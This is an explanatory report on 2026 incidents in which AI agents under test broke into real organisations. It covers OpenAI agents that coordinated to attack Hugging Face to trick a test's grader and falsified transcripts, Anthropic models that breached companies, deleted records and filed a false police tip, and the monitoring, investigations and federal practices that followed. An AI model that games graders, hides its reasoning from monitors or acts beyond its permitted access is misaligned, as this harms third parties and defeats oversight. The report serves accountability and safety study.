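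OpenAI could reconstruct months of activity because it had kept records and preserved the stored data when it took the failed service offline on July 5. It later found that an agent had used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential as early as May 13, and that agents had used several more on May 26. It has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July break-in.

On July 19 the agents had administrator access to part of the infrastructure investigators were relying on. Anyone with that much access, whether an agent, an intruder or an employee, may be able to alter the evidence. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such changes, though it does not prevent them.

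The usual method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. A common hash function has $2^{256}$ possible fingerprints, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, so finding a different text that matches a given fingerprint is impractical.

A hash chain calculates each record's fingerprint from the record and the fingerprint before it:

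$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ \text{record}_i)$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $h_i$ is the fingerprint of record $i$, and $h_0$ is an agreed starting value. Suppose a log has three records, and someone later changes the second to "09:04 Agent 12 reads its instructions". The fingerprints in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| $i$ | Original record | Original $h_i$ | $h_i$ after the change |
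|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Agent 12 starts its test | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:04 Agent 12 connects to an outside server | a95b | 30d4 |
| 3 | 09:05 Agent 12 stops | e208 | 6bf7 |

The third fingerprint changes even though the third record does not, because it is calculated partly from the second fingerprint. If the person leaves the old fingerprints in place, an auditor who recalculates them will find a mismatch at record 2. A more careful person would recalculate the whole chain, which takes a computer almost no time, making the altered log consistent with itself.

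Someone outside the company therefore has to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. An auditor who received e208 at 09:05 would see that the log now ends in 6bf7. The fingerprint doesn't contain the records, so the company can share it without sharing its users' conversations. The company also has to send new fingerprints often. The agents went from controlling one Hugging Face server process to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. If the company had sent a fingerprint only once a day, all the records from that period could have been open to undetected changes.

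A hash chain can show that a log hasn't changed since the system wrote it, but not that the log is accurate or complete. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), from an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, all on a small scale. A hash chain would have preserved those false entries.

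OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, reporting that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The best check on a disputed log entry is a second record from a machine the agent cannot control, such as separate network equipment. Comparing records from two companies can serve the same purpose, as it did on July 20.

### What OpenAI disclosed

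OpenAI announced its involvement a day after making the link. Its July 21 post said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention the team's observation in May or the June 27 alert. A reader could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had worked better than it had.

A week later, Hugging Face published a detailed, 23-page account of the attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted this account with OpenAI's brief update. The update did disclose that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. On August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI described the agents' activity since May. Willison's timeline of the talk includes the July outage, but not the staff observation in May or the June 27 alert.

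These warnings appeared 36 days after the first announcement, in the technical report of August 26. The report was 37 pages long, and the outside investigators published their own 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune (2026). Some delay was reasonable because OpenAI had to reconstruct the activity of a very large number of agents, but its own response to an alert in June should have been easier to find.

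Still, OpenAI eventually published facts that reflected badly on it, whereas Cruise left the worst part of its crash out of reports to a regulator. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week, and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. Voluntary disclosure had let OpenAI choose what to publish and when. A subpoena gives the state some of that control, whether or not any AI law required OpenAI to report the incident.

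### The guardrails that were not running

OpenAI ran the hacking tests without the guardrails on its public products to measure the most its models could do. After the incident, it tested those guardrails on what the models had done. The classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the models' answers as unsafe. A reviewing model, which checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. The instructions and surrounding software from its products could also make the models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

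The classifier result is the least informative because the test required hacking, so a classifier that flags hacking would also have flagged honest attempts and made the test useless. The reviewing model is more promising because it evaluates particular actions and might allow a permitted attack while blocking one on another company. But these experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them on an incident it already understood. They provide some reassurance about OpenAI's public products, but they also show that a developer's most capable models can run with the least protection, on its own machines, before customers see them.

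OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, the notes many models produce while working through a task. The monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the hacking tests. OpenAI says the system it runs now would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though the company improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. A page would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, which they did not do on June 27.

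OpenAI's new plan addresses both the missing monitors and the decision in June to let the test run, which staff made because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all training and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

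If everyone met these targets, a pause would follow an alert within about an hour. On July 19, the agents read the stored secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI is also developing a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers, and clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who must respond, and who may approve a restart. The planned triggers include attempts to get round restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents, so the behaviour that staff saw in May should qualify.

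The new rule will be hard to follow if there are many false alarms. Suppose a monitor reviews 100,000 agent runs a week, and 10 involve a serious breach. It catches 9 of these and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, or about 100. Staff then receive about 109 severe alerts a week, about 100 of them false. If each false alert takes 30 minutes to rule out, staff spend about 50 hours a week on them. They may start dismissing alerts too quickly, as hospital staff can with sepsis warnings. OpenAI has not published its monitors' false alarm rate.

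### Whether monitors will keep working

Monitors that read a model's reasoning are effective only if the model writes down what matters, and in this incident the agents often did. OpenAI found them "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the software that graded them, and one agent wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized." A monitor that reads such statements does not have to infer the agent's purpose from its commands.

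A system is monitorable to the extent that others can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports that in AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

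The Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the main results. Recent models could solve harder problems without writing out their working, so a monitor might have less to read. They were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to. In a simulated environment, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past their restrictions without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. Some models behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

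In these tests, researchers had instructed the models to leave content out of their reasoning. The institute gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. The models still had difficulty leaving the content out over very long texts, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The institute considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

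Mills (2026) observed in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. The two changes can look the same to the people reading the alerts. In the example of 100,000 runs, suppose the monitor deteriorates and catches only 5 of the 10 serious breaches. The weekly total falls from 109 alerts to 105, too small a drop to notice. Confirmed breaches fall from 9 to 5, and a manager might conclude that the models are behaving better.

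To tell the difference, a company has to measure how much its monitors miss. It can replay recordings of known breaches, or stage new ones, and count how many trigger an alert. OpenAI plans to check automatically whether its security controls are working. But recordings cover only behaviour that somebody has already discovered, and an agent may recognise a staged breach, as it may other tests.

In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what models can do, and that people cannot contain what they cannot see. This is a good argument against relying on containment alone, since OpenAI had tested its environment and the agents still got out. But tight restrictions become more important as monitors get weaker, because an agent without access to a system can do less damage there while nobody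 is watching. In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholar Winter (2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor also undermines accountability. A regulator or court can still hold a company responsible for the outcome, but will find it harder to establish what the agent did and which precaution would have prevented it.

The institute had to apply these lessons to its own testing. In August it reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had exceeded what their task allowed by taking sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests. It then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time, and reassessed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October 1 it was able to resume most testing.

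## Outside investigators inside AI companies

Nearly everything the public knows about the alerts OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in comes from OpenAI. The company did let three outside investigators examine how the AI agents behaved, and they published their findings on August 26, 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They studied models under test, not a deployed product.

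### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

OpenAI and the three investigators agreed to terms on July 29. The investigators planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI chose the period the investigators would examine. It ran from June 26, when OpenAI said a model first gained administrator access to an internal service, to July 13, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. Almost all the material the investigators saw dated from July 7 or later. The agreement set seven questions about the agents, such as what they did, why, and whether they concealed it. OpenAI added one of the seven, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the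 security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs.

The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It let them publish only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report, and they paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators were also free to say whether the redactions mattered, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed no other information important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

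The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the agents' improvised message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves or run the prototype that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

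At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out the gaps in a draft report, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied a set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The extra data corrected at least one misreading. The investigators had thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of some project, but it was usually the name of an agent that coordinated much of the others' work. To check how complete the new set was, they looked for the source transcripts of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 gives that estimate a margin of error of about six percentage points.

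The investigators could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in six days. Most ran to many millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Even at two million tokens each, reading them nonstop would take one person more than ten years. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading and checked what they could. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. They made errors, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The investigators did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. Running an open-weight model, like the one Hugging Face used for its own analysis, on OpenAI's machines might have avoided this conflict of interest if the model was good enough for the job.

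### What the investigators added

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. Early reports had said the agents broke in to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that they could already produce these within hours of setting up the message board.

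This changes what OpenAI should fix, because better protection for the answers would have done little to stop agents that already had them. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the investigators concluded that these tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Removing them would reduce the pressure to cheat, but it would not explain why so many agents were willing to attack another company. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

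Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the specific prompt it gave the agents. According to the outside report by Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI clearly told the agents to use only one particular weakness in the target software and warned them that any other approach would fail, so the break-in is hard to excuse as a misunderstanding of the task.

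### Whether the investigation was independent

One critic accused OpenAI of demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The criticism is fair about the scope. The investigation covered a period that began after staff had seen the agents' messages in May and ended before the July 19 alert. That period included the June 27 alert, but the investigators had no mandate to judge how staff responded. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not ask them to confirm it.

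The investigators set out almost all of these limits themselves. They also disclosed that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a report like theirs could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

OpenAI gave reasons for the dates, answered questions, and supplied more data than it had first offered. It also let the investigators process data ten times faster. The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent. Their account of the agents deserves a good deal of confidence, because they had most of the relevant records and explained how they checked them. But it provides no independent evidence on whether OpenAI should have acted sooner.

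### METR's proposal for deeper investigations

The day before it agreed to terms with OpenAI, METR published a much more ambitious plan. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that companies would systematically log cases in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions, and would investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

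Investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause. They might find, for instance, that a particular stage of training had rewarded similar cheating, and could test this by leaving out part of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changed. They would also assess whether the company's planned fix would address the cause. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

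The OpenAI investigation was of the narrower kind.

| Access METR proposed | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training |

METR based its case for regular investigations partly on 44 incidents in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. In these incidents, agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a test environment or fabricating results. The incidents show that the Hugging Face break-in was not an isolated event, but they cannot show how often agents misbehave without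 the total number of tasks. Companies could supply that number by systematically logging ordinary runs as well as bad ones.

### Assessors who stay at the company

Investigators who arrive after an incident can explain it, but they are too late to prevent it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident either, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It concludes that outside evaluators need the same access as employees.

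In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made a similar promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work. Anthropic gave the team's six members equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that it cannot veto publication.

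OpenAI's programme, announced on November 16, is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own assignment:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the company's controls and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.
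- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Transluce has published its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

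| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models and records for each assignment; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Payment | METR's standard policy is to take none | None for Transluce, though OpenAI covers its computing costs; METR's policy is the same |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
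| Publication | No company veto | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, with limits on what they may include |
| Who can end it | Anthropic, according to Gyges | The Apollo and Transluce pilots end after a fixed time, and OpenAI would have to agree to more |

Limits on publication weaken Transluce's independence. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. Under these terms, if Transluce had discovered the behaviour of the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in, it could not have told the public. It could still have told the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. The committee is a check on OpenAI's managers, but it belongs to the same organisation.

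Apollo has a different restriction, which is that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions, so readers should at least learn that something important is missing. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is standard for security flaws, which attackers could exploit, but there is less reason to delay a finding that a company ignored its own alarms.

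Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI replied to such criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that the field has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

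In September, Gyges (2026) criticized Anthropic's arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR was too small for the task and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave the group. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Gyges also doubted METR's independence, quoting METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

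METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite those ties. Anthropic's August risk report covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and METR could say whether it had done so. One such disagreement is encouraging, but it does not answer Gyges's point about authority, because METR could not make Anthropic act on its assessment.

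### Whether staff can speak to assessors

Documents show what a company recorded, and employees can tell an assessor which documents to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

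Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This rule can keep Apollo from publishing rumors as fact. But if an employee reports a problem and management denies it, Apollo cannot publish the report without other evidence. It may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Staff had recent reason to be cautious. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. According to the Associated Press (October 2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information,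 and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

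Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and which rules covered it. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks even when the recipient is an approved assessor. But if the person assigned to work with METR could lose their job over how they did it, other employees may say as little as possible. Written rules on what staff may tell assessors, with protection for those who follow them, would help both the staff and the company.

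### How accident investigators work

The critic of the OpenAI investigation wanted AI companies to give outsiders the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has. Federal law allows the board, which investigated Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, to enter an accident site and inspect records without a company's permission, and to subpoena documents and witnesses. The board decides what to investigate and writes its own conclusions.

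Companies still take part in NTSB investigations because the board needs engineers who understand the equipment. They cannot send lawyers or insurers as representatives, and they must follow the board's rules on releasing information. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash because the company had published details without approval. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company decided what the investigators could publish. The NTSB also has to protect trade secrets, but it can disclose them when public safety requires it.

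The board looks for the probable cause of an accident so that others can prevent the next one. It cannot fine or prosecute anyone, and a person suing for damages cannot use its accident report as evidence in court. This separation gives companies and witnesses less reason to withhold facts, while regulators and courts deal with blame. The separation is less clear in practice. When the board named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe accident, many people would have understood that as blame.

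An AI investigator with these powers could have chosen its own dates for the Hugging Face case, demanded the records of the June 27 alert, and sought access to the prototype. Proposals to make some AI investigations mandatory would be a step toward such powers. But the NTSB took 20 months to reach its conclusions on Tempe, while Wijk and colleagues published theirs about six weeks after the break-in. AI companies also replace their models much faster than car makers replace their cars.

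A board with subpoena power would also arrive after the harm. An assessor already working at OpenAI in May could have seen the agents' first messages two months before the break-in, if the agreement covered those training runs. This would have helped only if someone at the company had to listen to the assessor.

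## Anthropic's search of its records and the US federal incident practices

OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face gave other developers a reason to search their own records. Anthropic began its search on July 23, 2026, two days after the disclosure. It had also run hacking tests on models without their usual cyber safeguards, and it had kept transcripts of the tests. Staff stopped all hacking tests that day, and by the next day they had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three occurred during testing rather than deployment, and no customer was using the models.

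Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In each exercise, a model received a fictional scenario and had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

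- **Claude Opus 4.7**, in four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
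- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in. The earliest case dated from April, so evidence had been in Anthropic's own transcripts for about three months.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A company that reviewed a random 1% of these runs would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and reviewing 10% would raise that chance only to 47%.

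### The break-in the first search missed

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had left out. These runs contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the break-in on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

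Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public internet addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others as severe.

Finding the known cases is a useful check on the search, but a weak one. If a search catches each break-in with probability $q$, independently of the others, it catches all four with probability $q^4$. Setting

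$q^4 = 0.05$

gives $q \approx 0.47$. By the usual 95% convention, the result therefore rules out only searches that catch fewer than 47% of such break-ins. Even this is generous, because Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the search, and all four came from environments built by the same partner.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in the models' own aims and judgement. The models had often written that the systems they reached were part of a simulation, and Anthropic thought they believed this.

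In September, Anthropic still thought that properly sealed environments would have prevented the break-ins, but it also blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

The new explanation came from experiments on the stored transcripts. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the run, without the earlier context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real, which suggests that the original model had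 enough evidence and explained it away.

The revision also weakened Anthropic's most encouraging finding from July, that the newest of the three models, the internal research model, stopped by itself. When researchers reran it from different points, it usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck. Unlike the July report, the September account mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted records from its target.

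Closing the connection and correcting the prompt would have been enough if a false belief had been the only problem. A tendency to explain away evidence is harder to repair and can also mislead monitors. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. One that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk.

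Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written. Its first explanation was worse because it had published quickly, but the early report let the affected organisations start repairs and gave outsiders an account to question.

### Who had been reading the logs

Some of those questions came from Representative Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress, who asked in a letter of August 10 whether Anthropic had tested the models' stated beliefs with anything besides transcripts (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). They cited the company's own research, which found that models' written reasoning often omits what drives their behaviour.

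The members also asked whether Anthropic was monitoring the models during each incident and whether it had checked Irregular's environment. They asked why Irregular had not detected the break-ins, what logging and monitoring it used, and whether Anthropic had helped design or review these arrangements.

Anthropic replied on August 24. On September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and complained that the company had not released the logs. By then OpenAI had admitted that a team saw its agents' forbidden messages in May. Casar asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before July 23, whether they had collected network logs, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". Casar also asked whether the three incidents were the only ones, and a week later Anthropic disclosed the fourth.

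Anthropic describes reviewing samples, which is a partial answer, but it does not identify anyone responsible for reading network logs. That job could have been simple, because a machine that should have no internet access should send no traffic to the internet. A single outgoing connection would have been enough to raise an alarm, without anyone having to interpret the model's reasoning.

Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, which supports this view. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run with the September assessment, so outsiders can examine the most worrying case. It had earlier withheld other transcripts to protect the affected organisations.

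### The visa forms and the police tip

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more cases, again from its own tests and internal use, not from customers' use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
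- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the break-ins and said they had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations involved because they asked it not to and because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. More details of two cases became public because officials spoke about them.

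*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there, one in May and 19 in August. According to a department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), none of the applications had been processed and the model had not compromised the department's systems.

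The other case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on July 18 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description near the scene. Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam, for reasons police did not explain, and never reached homicide investigators.

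The police did not know that an AI model had written the tip until Anthropic told them. A false tip from a model can look just like one from a person, so the developer's records may be the only evidence of where it came from.

### Three kinds of delay

Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. That delay includes both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it took to tell the police. Hoefer counts at least three separate periods in the episode. The table separates the time from the event to its detection, from detection to notifying the affected organisation, and from notification to public disclosure.

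| Event | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins, the earliest in April | Up to about 3 months (found by July 24) | 3 days (July 27) | 3 days (July 30) |
| Fourth break-in, January | At least 6 months (transcripts found in August) | Dates not published | Public on September 9 |
| One visa application, May | About 4 to 5 months (late September) | About 1 to 2 weeks (October 8) | 1 day (October 9) |
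| 19 visa applications, August | About 1 to 2 months (late September) | About 1 to 2 weeks (October 8) | 1 day (October 9) |
| Police tip, July 18 | 72 days (September 28) | 9 days (October 7) | 2 days (October 9) |

Detection took longest wherever the dates allow a comparison. 81 days passed before the police heard about the tip, and Anthropic was unaware of it for 72 of them. The nine days between Anthropic finding the tip and the police hearing about it still need explaining, since Anthropic had contacted the organisations in the three break-ins within three days.

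Better monitoring shortens the first delay. The second depends on how quickly staff can confirm what happened and who has authority to contact outsiders. A short delay before public disclosure can be useful because it gives the affected organisation time to repair a weakness. In Philadelphia the police announced the tip themselves, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), while Anthropic was still preparing its report for release that day.

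A legal deadline often starts when a company learns of an event, as it does in the federal order on car crashes, so it can shorten only the delay between learning of the event and reporting it. A company that never searched its transcripts would never miss the deadline, so a reporting rule also needs to include some duty to search for incidents.

### The White House demand

The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, responded to Anthropic's disclosures on October 9. Its leaders said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. They told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and to provide "remediation services" to anyone harmed. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers.

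The task force called the process "not optional", but its statement did not define an incident, cite a statute or set a penalty. Curi and colleagues noted that it was unclear how the government would enforce the demand. The statement mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies. AI leaders had signed a self-policing agreement at the White House in September, which President Trump described as "morally binding", according to ABC News.

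At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

### The ten federal practices

On October 16, the federal agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more detailed advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say the practices may also apply to deployers.

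| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls<br>2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Check and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit the harm and shut down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

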